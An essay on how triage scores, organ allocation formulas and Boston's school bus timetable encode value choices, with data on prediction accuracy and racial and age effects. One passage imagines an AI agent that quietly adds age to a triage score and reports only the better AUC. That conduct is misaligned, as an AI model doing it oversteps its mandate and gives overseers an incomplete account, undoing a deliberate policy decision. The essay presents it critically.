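A patient with a SOFA score of 8 is in the top band in Maryland but not in the other two states. Maryland's 2021 protocol gives patients one to four priority points depending on their SOFA band, and adds three if another illness will probably kill them within a year. A patient with mild organ failure and advanced cancer therefore gets the same priority as one whose organs are failing almost completely.

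Some triage plans exclude certain patients before scoring them. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the exclusion criteria in several plans. New York's plan excludes patients with conditions that are almost always fatal, such as burns with a predicted survival of 10 percent or less. A framework from Saskatchewan goes much further, excluding people with moderate or severe heart failure and people aged 80 or over who are at least mildly frail.

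A triage score can also decide whether a patient keeps a ventilator. Under New York's 2015 rules, each patient has the ventilator for a set period, called a time trial. Staff then recalculate the score, and a patient who isn't doing well enough can lose the ventilator to someone else. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applied these rules to the records of a New York City hospital system from spring 2020. Over a 15-day crisis, about 164 of 674 patients would have been refused a ventilator or taken off one, and about 94 percent of those 164 would have been taken off.

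Small differences between triage plans change which patients get the lowest priority for a ventilator. Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, applied New York's rules and another prominent framework, by White and Lo, to 40,439 admissions. New York's rules put 9 percent in the lowest-priority group and White and Lo's put 4 percent there, but only 1.6 percent were in that group under both.

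### Three aims, three different patients

Suppose one ventilator is free and three people will die without it. The figures are invented.

| Patient | Arrived | Chance of surviving with the ventilator | Further years if they survive | Expected life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | First | 50% | 12 | 6 |
| Q | Second | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| R | Third | 60% | 40 | 24 |

Using the same set of prognoses, a hospital would give the ventilator to P under first come, first served, to Q if it wants to save the most lives, and to R if it wants to save the most life-years.

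Officials could combine lives and life-years, but they would have to decide how many life-years saving a life should count for. Choosing Q over R gains 0.2 of an expected life and gives up 16 expected life-years, so Q comes first only if saving a life counts for more than 80 life-years. Better data can't determine how much it should count for, just as it can't determine the value of a household-hour on the grid.

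Grouping scores into bands involves another judgment. If Q and R both have SOFA scores below 8, they have equal priority under New York's rules, and a lottery decides between them. Wide bands avoid ranking people on differences too small to mean much, but they discard information about who is more likely to live.

Order of arrival isn't neutral either. Walsh and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that it can penalize people who have trouble getting to a hospital, lack accurate information about the pandemic or distrust the health system.

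### How well the score predicts deaths

Researchers tested criteria adapted from New York's 2015 rules on a random sample of 205 patients who went on ventilators at three New York City hospitals in spring 2020. Under the criteria, 117 of them would have been refused a ventilator or taken off one, but 28 of those 117 survived.

The criteria had some predictive value, since 24 percent of the patients who met them survived, compared with 42 percent of the rest. But the gain from acting on them could have been small. If each of the 117 ventilators had gone to one new patient, and those patients had survived at the sample's overall rate of 32 percent, about 37 would have lived. That would have been a net gain of nine lives, but it would have required taking ventilators from 28 patients who in fact survived.

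The simulation by Walsh and colleagues suggested that the rules might backfire. Of the patients who would have gone without a ventilator, 44.4 percent would have survived with one, compared with only 34.8 percent of those who received a reassigned one. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = .06). Much of the problem came from patients who had been on a ventilator for at least a week and had middling scores, or low scores that had stopped improving. They made up nearly half of those who would have gone without, and 61 percent of them survived. When the researchers split the lowest priority group by current score, the survival rate among patients who would have gone without fell to 25.3 percent, but about 24 more patients had to give up a ventilator.

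*Performance of Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines* (2021) tested SOFA score bands, those bands combined with chronic illnesses, and raw SOFA scores on 2,272 patients from STOP-COVID, a study of critically ill people with COVID-19 at many US hospitals. All three predicted deaths only modestly well.

Hermsen and colleagues measured how well triage scores predict death, using data from 22 Midwestern hospitals. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a score assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so random guessing gets 0.5. In the hospitals they held back for testing, SOFA got 0.54 and New York's bands got 0.51. Adding age raised the AUC to 0.62, which is still not high. SOFA alone predicted death rates of 13 percent for patients under 40 and 14 percent for those over 80. The actual rates were 5 percent and 31 percent.

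One combined score, SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18), counts ten years of age as 2.6 points. Lower scores get priority. A 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 9 gets about 12, and a 75-year-old with a SOFA score of 4 gets about 19, so the younger patient goes first. New York's bands would put the older patient first.

### Race and the same score

Miller and colleagues used 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015 to check whether equal SOFA scores meant equal risk of death for Black and White patients. The median score was 4 in both groups. But in Pennsylvania's highest-priority band, 2.7 percent of Black patients' stays ended in death, compared with 3.8 percent of White patients', so SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk relative to White patients'. The kidney score contributed to this, because Black patients have higher creatinine on average than White patients with equally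 healthy kidneys. The platelet score instead underestimated Black patients' relative risk.

To see how many people this affected, the researchers raised the cutoffs for Black patients by two points, the amount needed to make death rates match among those who qualified. In a severe shortage, when only the top band gets care, the correction moved 15.6 percent of Black patients' stays up in priority under Pennsylvania's system. In a mild shortage it moved up 2.3 percent, but that was more than half of the stays in which a Black patient would have been turned away.

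Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores* summarizes a 27-hospital analysis by Ashana and colleagues that found a similar error. SOFA would have wrongly kept 9 percent of all Black patients out of the top priority band. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the error.

*Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues, 2021), however, found no racial disparities at two hospitals. Miller and colleagues reply that this study compared how many patients of each race fell into each band, not how many in each band survived. But their own data predate COVID-19, and they could not establish what caused the difference.

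At Yale, Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues (2021) compared the scores of 2,320 patients in *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*. Twenty percent of Black patients had a high score (6 or more), compared with 14 percent of White patients and 11 percent of Hispanic patients. After adjustment for age, chronic illness and other factors, the odds of a high score were still 49 percent higher for Black patients than for White patients. The score may have been accurate, because Black patients may have been sicker when they arrived. Tolchin and colleagues point to unequal housing, work and access to care as likely reasons.

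### What a perfect prediction would leave open

If a blood test could predict with certainty who would survive on a ventilator, the error that Miller and colleagues found would disappear. No hospital would take a ventilator from someone about to recover and give it to someone who was going to die. Miscalibration, a mismatch between predicted and actual risks, is a technical fault that better data can reduce.

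But suppose the test showed that Q and R would both recover. With only one ventilator, the hospital would still have to decide whether R's extra 30 years should count, or whether Q should get it for arriving earlier. The test wouldn't resolve the problem in the Yale finding either. If Black patients arrive sicker because of how they have had to live and work, an accurate test will correctly show worse odds for them. They will then get fewer ventilators under a rule that maximizes survivors, and whether to accept that is a political decision.

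Miller and colleagues describe a reserve system as one possible response. Officials set aside some ventilators for certain groups, for example people from disadvantaged ZIP codes, and staff rank patients only within each category. Organ allocation systems have used the same idea. In optimization terms, a reserve is a constraint, and it can reduce the number of lives saved if the patients it favors are less likely to survive.

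Even a technical repair can involve a contested choice. Raising the cutoffs for Black patients corrected the error in the data, but Hermsen and colleagues argue that legal, political and practical reasons rule out using race in a real triage score. They would rather fix the score itself. In *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested an updated version, released in October 2025, on 64,015 patients at one Boston hospital. They found no significant racial differences in how well it separated survivors from those who died, though race was unknown for 14 percent of patients, who died at almost twice the overall rate. The score was much worse at separating the two groups among patients over 75 than among those under 45.

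### Do lives, life-years and racial equality conflict?

Debates about triage often assume that they do. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption with 3,707 ventilator admissions from hospitals around Rochester, New York. The simulation paired patients at random, with one ventilator per pair, and gave it to whichever patient a protocol ranked higher. That patient was given their actual outcome, and the other was assumed to die. The table shows lives and life-years saved per 1,000 patients, compared with a lottery.

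| Protocol | Lives saved | Life-years saved | Lives, Black patients | Lives, Hispanic patients | Lives, White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 3,419 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado 2020 (SOFA, chronic illness, age) | 26.3 | 2,681 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| Raw SOFA score | 16.6 | 842 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York 2015 | 13.1 | 409 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
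| Maryland 2021 | 8.5 | 423 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

Protocols that saved more lives generally also saved more life-years, because younger patients were both more likely to survive and likely to live longer afterward. About 93 percent of patients under 25 survived, compared with 50 percent of those over 85. The two aims can still conflict in individual pairs like Q and R, but such pairs were too rare in this population to create a conflict overall.

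Saving the most lives conflicted with spreading the gains equally across racial groups. Black and Hispanic patients were on average 8 to 11 years younger than White patients, so giving priority to the young helped them most. Herington and colleagues say that choosing New York's rules for the sake of equality would be "levelling down," depriving Black and Hispanic patients of large gains for little benefit to anyone else. I think this understates what White patients have at stake. Moving from the age rule to New York's would save about nine more of every 1,000 White patients but lose about 86 more of every 1,000 Black patients and 133 more of every 1,000 Hispanic patients, so the choice is distributive. Replacing Maryland's protocol with raw SOFA scores comes closer to a technical improvement, since all three groups do better.

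The result also depends on how one measures equality. After adjustment for age, survival under the age rule was slightly lower for Black patients (68 percent) than for White patients (71 percent), even though that rule looks the most favorable to Black patients in the table.

These figures come from a single hospital system, and the simulation never reassigns a ventilator, although reassignment accounted for nearly all the rationing in Walsh and colleagues' simulation. The difference in lives saved also shrinks as supply improves. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, the age rule saves only about three more lives per 1,000 than New York's rule.

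### How the rules changed, and how seldom anyone used them

Many triage rules changed during the pandemic for reasons other than accuracy. In 2020 the civil rights office of the US health department warned hospitals not to deny care because of stereotypes, judgments about quality of life, or judgments about a person's worth based on disability or age. Pennsylvania and Tennessee revised their plans that year after complaints from disability advocates. Many states reduced the role of age or dropped it. Colorado modified its SOFA score in 2021 to reduce racial bias from creatinine.

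Tolchin and colleagues report that planners widely rejected saving life-years as a goal because it would disadvantage disabled people, older people and marginalized racial groups, who tend to have shorter life expectancies. However, Desert Care Network's *Crisis Care Guidelines* base their framework on saving both lives and life-years.

Removing age reduced the number of lives saved in the Rochester simulation, where the age rule saved 12.5 more per 1,000 patients than raw SOFA scores did. Hermsen and colleagues want to restore age, arguing that federal law allows much more use of it than of race, sex or disability, and that the civil rights office's informal guidance was never tested in court. Someone who thinks an 80-year-old has an equal claim to treatment could accept all their data and still disagree. An AI agent asked to make a triage score more accurate would probably add age too.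 If it reported only the better AUC, that would be silent optimization, and it would undo a decision officials had made on purpose.

Formal ventilator rationing was very rare. Walsh and colleagues cite one case in New York City in spring 2020. Yale's hospitals approved a protocol but never activated it, and none of the 22 hospitals that Hermsen and colleagues studied activated theirs. *540 Burn-Specific Triage Guidelines in State-Based Crisis Standards of Care* (Chrisco, Williams and colleagues, 2022) notes that several states did put crisis standards into effect. But the shortages behind those decisions also involved staff, beds and protective equipment, so a state could declare a crisis without any hospital taking a patient off a ventilator. Almost everything known about how these rules would work therefore comes from applying them afterward to patients who got the care they needed.

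## How do organ allocation systems choose between patients?

Transplant services ration organs every day, so their rules, unlike those for ventilators, have a long record of use. JD Supra's *GAO Recommends Reforms to Organ Transplantation Oversight* reports about 41,000 transplants from deceased donors in the United States in 2024, with more than 100,000 people still waiting. Both the US and the UK rank waiting patients by formula. Most of the public argument about the UK's liver formula came after its launch, whereas people in the US argued for years about the kidney and lung formulas before they took effect.

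### How the UK liver score works

Until March 2018, the UK offered each liver to a transplant center based on geographic zone, and the center gave it to the patient it judged to need it most. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, then introduced a national ranking of patients. Its public description of the scheme, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, lists two aims, which are to gain more years of life from the available livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list.

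The ranking applies only to livers from brain-dead donors. A liver from a donor whose heart has stopped still goes to a center, which chooses the patient. For livers from brain-dead donors, "super-urgent" patients come first. A computer then picks about one in ten of the remaining livers at random for people with "variant syndromes," such as unbearable itching, whose suffering the usual blood tests don't capture. The rest go to people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, ranked by the Transplant Benefit Score.

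For each of these patients, the computer makes two predictions. One model, M1, estimates how long the patient would survive over the next five years without a transplant. Another, M2, estimates how long the patient would survive over the same five years with this particular liver. The score is the second figure minus the first. If *S*₀(*t*) is the chance of being alive at time *t* without the transplant and *S*₁(*t*) is the chance with it, then in effect

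score = ∫₀⁵ [*S*₁(*t*) − *S*₀(*t*)] d*t*

The models use seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient. The score is measured in days and can't exceed about 1,826, or five years. The compatible patient with the highest score gets the first offer of the liver, and if that patient's team declines it, the offer goes to the patient with the next-highest score.

### What a five-year cut-off hides

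Suppose one liver is available for two patients, and that the predictions are certain. The figures are invented.

| Patient | Years left without a transplant | Years left with one | Gain counted over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 | 40 | 2 | 7 | 17 | 37 |
| Aged 62 | 1 | 15 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 14 |

A score that counts only the first five years ranks the older patient first, because that patient gains four years in that period and the younger patient gains two. The score leaves out the other 35 of the 37 years the younger patient stands to gain. The younger patient ranks first only if the score counts more than 17 years.

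The designers chose a five-year cap largely because five-year follow-up data was readily available and longer follow-up data was not. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the designers' explanation in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The essay also quotes a patient group that warned in 2015, three years before launch, that the cap "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients."

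The cap also makes M2 nearly the same for everyone, at around four and a half years, because about 85 percent of recipients live at least five years. Most of the difference between patients' scores therefore comes from M1, which estimates how soon they would die without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the scheme mostly ranks people by need, although its designers justified it by its attention to benefit.

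A longer horizon would have its own problems, because M1 has to be fitted to data from people who stayed on the list, and few stay long. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* methods paper, from November 2021, reports so little data beyond two years that the statisticians replaced the measured survival curve with a simulated one, based on other registries and clinical judgment. Doctors had also generally given livers to the sickest patients, so a model that simply dropped those patients when they got a transplant would make waiting look safer than it is. The original model corrected for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who were still waiting. A 20-year prediction would depend even more on such adjustments.

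The designers had a technical reason for stopping at five years, but the decision still favored one group of patients over another. They could have kept the five-year data and constrained how livers were shared among age groups, as Narayanan and colleagues suggest. They did something similar for cancer when they updated the score. They ran 14 simulations, and one of the main outcomes they compared was how often a cancer patient ranked first.

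### Did fewer people die waiting?

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), the scheme's own evaluation, found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that survival after a transplant did not get worse. Patients also lived longer than before, measured from the day they joined the list.

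The later record is less encouraging. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, follows adults who were not super-urgent from the date they joined the list:

| Joined the list | Transplanted within a year | Still waiting after a year | Died or became too ill within a year | Died or became too ill within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 19% | 11% | 14% |
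| 2015/16 | 67% | 18% | 10% | 12% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 14% | 11% | – |
| **Scheme begins** | | | | |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 16% | 6% | 9% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 19% | 8% | 9% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 25% | 9% | 12% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 26% | 8% | 13% (first six months only) |

The early improvement has almost disappeared on the two-year measure. But since 2021, a smaller share of patients has received a liver within a year than before the scheme, and a slightly smaller share has died or become too ill for a transplant in that time. We would expect this if the score were identifying the patients in most danger while everyone's chance of a transplant fell. The pandemic disrupted the service, and changing how patients are ranked doesn't increase the supply of livers.

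A before-and-after comparison also can't show how much of the early gain came from the score, because the UK switched from regional to national offering of livers on the day it introduced the score. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that some of the gain came from sending livers to regions with sicker patients.

### Who waited longer?

The best evidence on age is a 2024 modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient groups. Its researchers already knew that the scheme had redirected livers from younger to older patients, made death rates similar across ages and reduced short-term deaths on the waiting list. To find out why, they ran the score on data from 1,808 patients assessed at Scotland's transplant unit, supplemented with synthetic data.

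The score gave patients aged 60 and over a median of 1,317 days of benefit and those aged 25 to 49 a median of 706, although the older group was no sicker by the standard blood-test measures. Predicted survival with a transplant was almost the same, at 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger, so the difference came from predicted survival without one, which was 263 and 861 days. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer while too well to meet the usual minimum for joining the list, whereas many younger patients had to be severely ill to score that high. The US and continental European scores used for comparison favored neither age group.

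News coverage sometimes exaggerated how much the score disadvantaged younger patients. A liver specialist told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could ever score high enough for priority. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years. But another 285 people in that age group, about two thirds of the total, had received livers by other routes. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites NHS figures, first reported by the BBC, showing that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than people over 60.

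The scheme is easier to defend in practice than in the invented example, which had only one liver, because more livers keep arriving. If a 62-year-old will die within nine months without a transplant and a 30-year-old can wait more than two years, treating the older patient first may save both, though the younger one waits longer. The argument is good if the predictions are right and the next liver comes soon enough.

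In the joint response, one patient describes waiting more than three years and having to stop working by the second year. Another, who received a transplant at 27, describes having planned suicide while on the list. The score counts a day of such waiting as a day alive, the same as a day in good health. The groups asked for quality of life to count, but acknowledged that it is hard to measure fairly across diseases.

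According to the study, short follow-up and biased waiting-list data may distort the predictions, so they may overstate how much sooner older patients die than younger patients with similar test results. As with ventilators, officials would still have to make a choice even if the predictions improved. They could equalize the risk of death, as the scheme roughly did, or equalize the wait, which the patient groups accept the scheme was never meant to do.

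### When cancer seemed to prolong life

The score's treatment of cancer looked more like a plain mistake. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a March 2023 letter to The Lancet, Attia, Rowe and colleagues simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then added cancer and changed nothing else. Adding a small tumor roughly doubled the predicted survival without a transplant, which lowered the score and made an offer less likely.

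Real patients with cancer had fared badly too. In the scheme's first three years, they rarely received livers based on their scores, and they were 58 percent more likely than other liver patients to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated. The scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer, fitted to different groups of people. Each model could look reasonable on its own, and the absurdity appeared only when somebody ran the same patient through both.

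The Lancet printed two responses in July, both titled *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, which a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay summarizes. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) pointed out that young people with cancer have more stable livers and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also stressed that the score had reduced waiting-list deaths. Qu and Schmelzle (2023) noted that MELD, the severity score used in the US and much of Europe, has its own problems with cancer. The original critics, Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023), replied in the same issue under the same title.

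More stable livers might explain why cancer patients as a group survived longer on the list, but not why adding a tumor should double the same patient's estimated life expectancy. NHS Blood and Transplant had already updated the estimates in October 2022, partly because it was concerned that cancer patients were getting so few offers. But in the 2021 version of the new estimates, being a hospital inpatient oddly cut the predicted risk of death on the list by almost half. In May 2023 the organization set the effect of inpatient status to zero. The patient groups were still asking in 2025 whether the cancer fix had worked.

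### Eight days in September 2019

On September 11, 2019, NHS Blood and Transplant launched new kidney and pancreas schemes in a release that accidentally altered the liver scheme. The ninety-month review calls this an "unexpected and untested change" that affected how many non-urgent patients appeared by name when the computer matched a liver. Staff removed the change on September 19.

At the scheme's average rate, about 18 livers from brain-death donors would have become available in those eight days. For each one, the software may have produced a different list of candidates from the one the approved rules required. A committee had backed the five-year horizon, but no one had decided to add these patients to the lists or drop them. Checking the code for errors might not have caught the problem, since a program can run without errors and still rank the wrong people. A more direct test is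 to run recent donors through the old and new versions and compare the lists. AI agents that maintain this kind of software will need the same test, even when their task concerns a different organ.

### Changing the UK scheme

NHS Blood and Transplant opened a formal review of the scheme and invited patients and the public to contribute. Its senior managers will make the final decision, according to the British Liver Trust. PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood, described the draft recommendations in its *NLOS* response from September 2025. They would replace the benefit score with one based on need, including measures such as quality of life, and stop using age as an unadjusted variable. Patients would get an appeals process and a tool for calculating their own score. The charity backed these changes but complained that adjustments the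 advisory group had agreed to had not been implemented for more than five years.

The web calculator may be more important than it seems. Narayanan and colleagues retell the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who learned of the score by accident and asked the NHS to explain it. She was told repeatedly that she wouldn't understand. The calculator, built by a surgeon and his team, showed her how heavily her age counted against her.

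The review was complete by December 2025. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the review's implementation. Rowe had co-written the letter about cancer.

### Lungs by points

The US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, or OPTN, writes national allocation rules under the oversight of a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). Its committees include patients and donor families as well as doctors. In March 2023 it introduced "continuous distribution" for lungs. The old system sorted candidates into groups, partly by distance, so someone just outside a boundary could rank below a less urgent patient just inside it. The new one adds up points out of 100. At launch the weights were:

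| What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of dying soon without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 (20 points) or a past living donor (5) | 25 |
| Blood type, height or antibodies that make a match hard to find | 15 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 |

To help set these numbers, the OPTN asked professionals and the public to compare goals two at a time. A participant might say that urgency matters two and a half times as much as efficient transport, which corresponds to weights of 25 and 10. A committee combined the answers with computer simulations of who would receive lungs under different weights, then published a proposal for comment. The board approved it in December 2021.

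The lung score also covers only the five years after the transplant, so publishing the weights left at least one choice about time hidden. But anyone can see its preference for the young, which gives a child 20 points, and argue that the number should be 10 or 30. In the UK liver score, the preference for older patients emerged from two survival models, and researchers had to run simulations to measure it. The general case for such systems, made in a BMJ blog post, is that algorithms force people to state their values and how much each should count.

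### The kidney argument

David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes the OPTN's longest public argument, which was over kidneys. In the 2000s, the network's experts proposed ranking patients largely by the extra years of life a kidney would give them. Unlike the designers of the UK liver system, they did not cap the count at five years. Their formula would have given younger patients many of the kidneys that were going to older ones.

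The network took the idea to public meetings, where patients and doctors objected. A later version would have matched many donors and recipients by age, and federal civil rights officials warned that it could be unlawful discrimination. The rule that took effect in December 2014 was a compromise. The 20 percent of kidneys expected to last longest go first to the 20 percent of adult candidates expected to live longest after a transplant. For most other kidneys, time spent waiting counts heavily. Waiting time now counts from the start of dialysis, even if a doctor referred the patient for a transplant years later. This helped many Black patients, whom doctors had often referred late.

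The final rule would probably have gained fewer life-years than the original formula, but it left older patients a substantial share of the kidneys. Narayanan and colleagues credit public participation with exposing flaws the designers had missed and making the result more legitimate. They also note that the process took a decade, while a far worse system stayed in place. The burden of that delay fell on patients who died or became too ill for a transplant.

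Lawsuits can also override public deliberation. The Markup's *How a Group of Health Executives Transformed the Liver Transplant System* (2023), an investigation with The Washington Post, traces the current US liver allocation rules to a 2018 lawsuit. The new rules favored states with longer waiting lists, especially New York and California. Transplants fell sharply in some Southern and Midwestern states with higher death rates from liver disease.

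### Where continuous distribution stands in 2026

After lung allocation switched to a points system, more lungs went to patients out of turn. An organ procurement organization, which recovers organs and offers them to hospitals, may skip patients on the list when it fears that nobody will accept an organ in time. Skipping can save an organ that would otherwise go to waste, but the patients passed over lose the priority that the system's public weights gave them. HRSA (2026) linked a proposed revision of the lung policy to this increase and took public comments until July 3.

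The OPTN board has also changed the weights by emergency action. HRSA says the aim was to place lungs more efficiently and reduce the distance they travel, and that every candidate's score changed as a result. Changing the weights can reverse the order of two patients even if neither patient's health changes. Suppose one patient gets 80 percent of the points for urgency and 30 percent of those for transport, while a less urgent patient nearby gets 60 and 70 percent. They tie on everything else. Under the original weights, which give urgency 25 points and transport 10, the more urgent patient leads by 23 points to 22. If transport is worth 15 points instead, with the extra five taken from a category where the two are equal, the nearby patient leads by 25.5 to 24.5. The order reverses once transport is worth more than 12.5 points.

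The new order might still save more lives if it means fewer lungs go to waste. That depends partly on evidence about refusals and travel, and partly on how much extra risk an urgent patient should bear to make the system run better. In February 2026, before the change had a date, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) wrote in a letter that patients could not tell how it would affect their scores or their wait. The foundation also raised concerns about how the unanimous recommendations of the OPTN's own lung committee were being considered.

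Other organs have not moved to continuous distribution as lungs have. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says that the agency told the OPTN to pause related work until it had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. In January 2026 officials were reviewing three draft proposals: a definition of "offer," a faster process for hard-to-place kidneys, and ways to get members to follow the rules. HRSA's *Building a Better Transplant System* adds that some committee work stopped temporarily while the agency changed contractors. The federal government has separately commissioned a study of how to develop OPTN policy more quickly.

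### Was the public argument worth the time?

The US process produced weights that patients can read and dispute, and it stopped a large shift of kidneys from older to younger patients that many of those affected would not accept. But the process was slow. The lung system it produced is so complicated that a small change in the value given to transport can reorder the list. The process also could not make organizations follow the list's order when they had a hard-to-place organ and little time.

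The UK was hardly faster, though. A patient group pointed out the five-year problem in 2015, and the draft recommendation on age came in 2025. The US argument over kidneys took about as long, but it happened before the new rule affected anyone's place in line. While the arguments went on, US patients remained under the old kidney system, which everyone involved already knew was flawed, and UK patients were subject to the flawed new score. Patients such as Meredith had no way to appeal it.

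The two histories involve different organs and health systems, so comparing them can't show how much public involvement is best, but it does suggest that some of the delay was avoidable. Before launch, NHS Blood and Transplant could have published the ages of the patients likely to receive livers under a five-year horizon and a longer one, and asked people which they preferred. The longer horizon would have required rough assumptions, but the comparison would still have shown the public what the 2015 warning was about.

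## How can choosing routes and timetables set groups against each other?

Boston's school district consulted families for more than a year before publishing a new school timetable, but still had to abandon it about two weeks later. The district had recently used closely related tools to redraw its bus routes, which saved about $5 million with little argument. Both projects aimed to run fewer buses, but the new timetable would also have changed when thousands of families had to get up and collect their children.

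### Fifty fewer buses

Boston's school district spent more on transportation per student than any other in the US, over a tenth of its $1 billion budget. According to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*, the routes were so complicated because parents could choose from about ten schools, some schools drew students from more than 20 ZIP codes, and roughly 5,000 students needed a bus to their door. Ten employees spent thousands of hours drawing the routes by hand.

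The district held a contest for a better method, and a team from MIT won. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the team's program. The program assigns students to stops within a maximum walking distance, using as few stops as possible, and links the stops into trips. The cheapest routes for one school may leave its buses badly placed for the next, so the program produces several sets of trips for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides. It then picks one set per school so that as many buses as possible can go on to serve another school.

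The hand-drawn routes used 650 buses and the program's routes needed 530, but the district removed only 50 buses in the first year to keep the transition smooth. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes, and the program kept every ride under an hour. Some children probably got longer rides even though the average held steady, but the limits on walking and riding kept any individual loss small. For students and taxpayers, this was close to a purely technical improvement.

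### When start times became a decision

A bus can serve up to three schools in a morning if they open at different times. Suppose three schools each need ten buses. If they open at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same ten buses can serve all of them, but if they all open at 8:30, the district needs 30. Parents and staff liked 8:00 to 8:30 best, so using fewer buses meant giving some families a start time they didn't want.

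To share that burden, a 1990 Boston policy divided the schools into three tiers that were supposed to rotate through the start times every five years. The district never enforced it, and most schools kept their 1990 times. By 2017, 74 percent of high school students started before 8 a.m., although pediatricians recommend 8:30 or later for teenagers. Elementary schools in wealthier neighborhoods tended to start later, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. Route Fifty reports that 30 percent of Black students started before 8 a.m., compared with 10 percent of white students.

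The routing project treated start times as fixed, but the new project let the program change them, so the task was no longer mainly technical. Better routing alone had saved 120 buses, leaving 530. With new start times, Bertsimas and colleagues could get down to 450, but the district could save those 80 buses only by changing some families' mornings and afternoons. An engineer could easily have missed this difference, because the goal still seemed to be using fewer buses.

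There were far too many possible timetables to plan routes for each one. The team therefore calculated a cost for every pair of schools, which was low when buses could finish at one school and reach the other with little waiting or empty driving. If *t*ₛ is the start time of school *S*, the transportation part of the problem is

minimize Σ *c*(*S*, *t*ₛ, *S*′, *t*ₛ′), summed over pairs of schools

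The program starts with one timetable, finds the best times for a few schools while holding the rest fixed, and repeats this with other schools until it finds no further improvement. Because the costs depend on pairs of schools, moving one school can disrupt the buses of several others. Granting exceptions after the timetable came out was therefore expensive.

The team could then add other goals, including teenagers' sleep, earlier dismissal for young children, the needs of special education programs, and fairness between groups. Each goal needed a weight or a limit. Bus data could show how many more buses a later high school start would require, but not how much extra sleep for a teenager would justify sending a five-year-old home at 1:55 p.m. Parents' preferences were especially expensive to satisfy because even a slight improvement in the team's satisfaction score required many more buses.

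### What families saw, and when

*Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the proposed timetable would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74 to 6 percent, and the share of elementary students dismissed after 4 p.m. from 33 to 15 percent. The timetable would have saved another $12 million a year. But about 85 percent of schools would have changed their times, with a median change of one hour.

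The district also checked how the proposed start times would affect racial groups. About 54 percent of students in each major group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., according to *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review. Under the old times, that slot was the most common one only for white students, and just 39 percent of them had it.

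Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times*, a November 2017 slide presentation to the School Committee, counted about 20,000 people as "engaged," though roughly half of these were website views. In the survey, 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff rated possible start times from "strongly dislike" to "strongly like." Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates. At one large elementary school, every start time on the list had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it.

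From these answers, the district learned which times people preferred in general, but not whether a parent who supported later high school starts would accept a dismissal two hours earlier at a particular elementary school. Citizens for Public Schools (2018), an advocacy group, complained to the School Committee that in 18 months of consultation the district had never shown parents the actual changes.

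The committee approved the plan unanimously on December 6, 2017. The district published each school's new time the following night, so most families learned only after the vote how the policy would affect them. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reports that 17 schools, mostly elementary and K–8, would have opened at least two hours earlier. Mendell Elementary's dismissal would have moved from 4:10 to 1:55 p.m.

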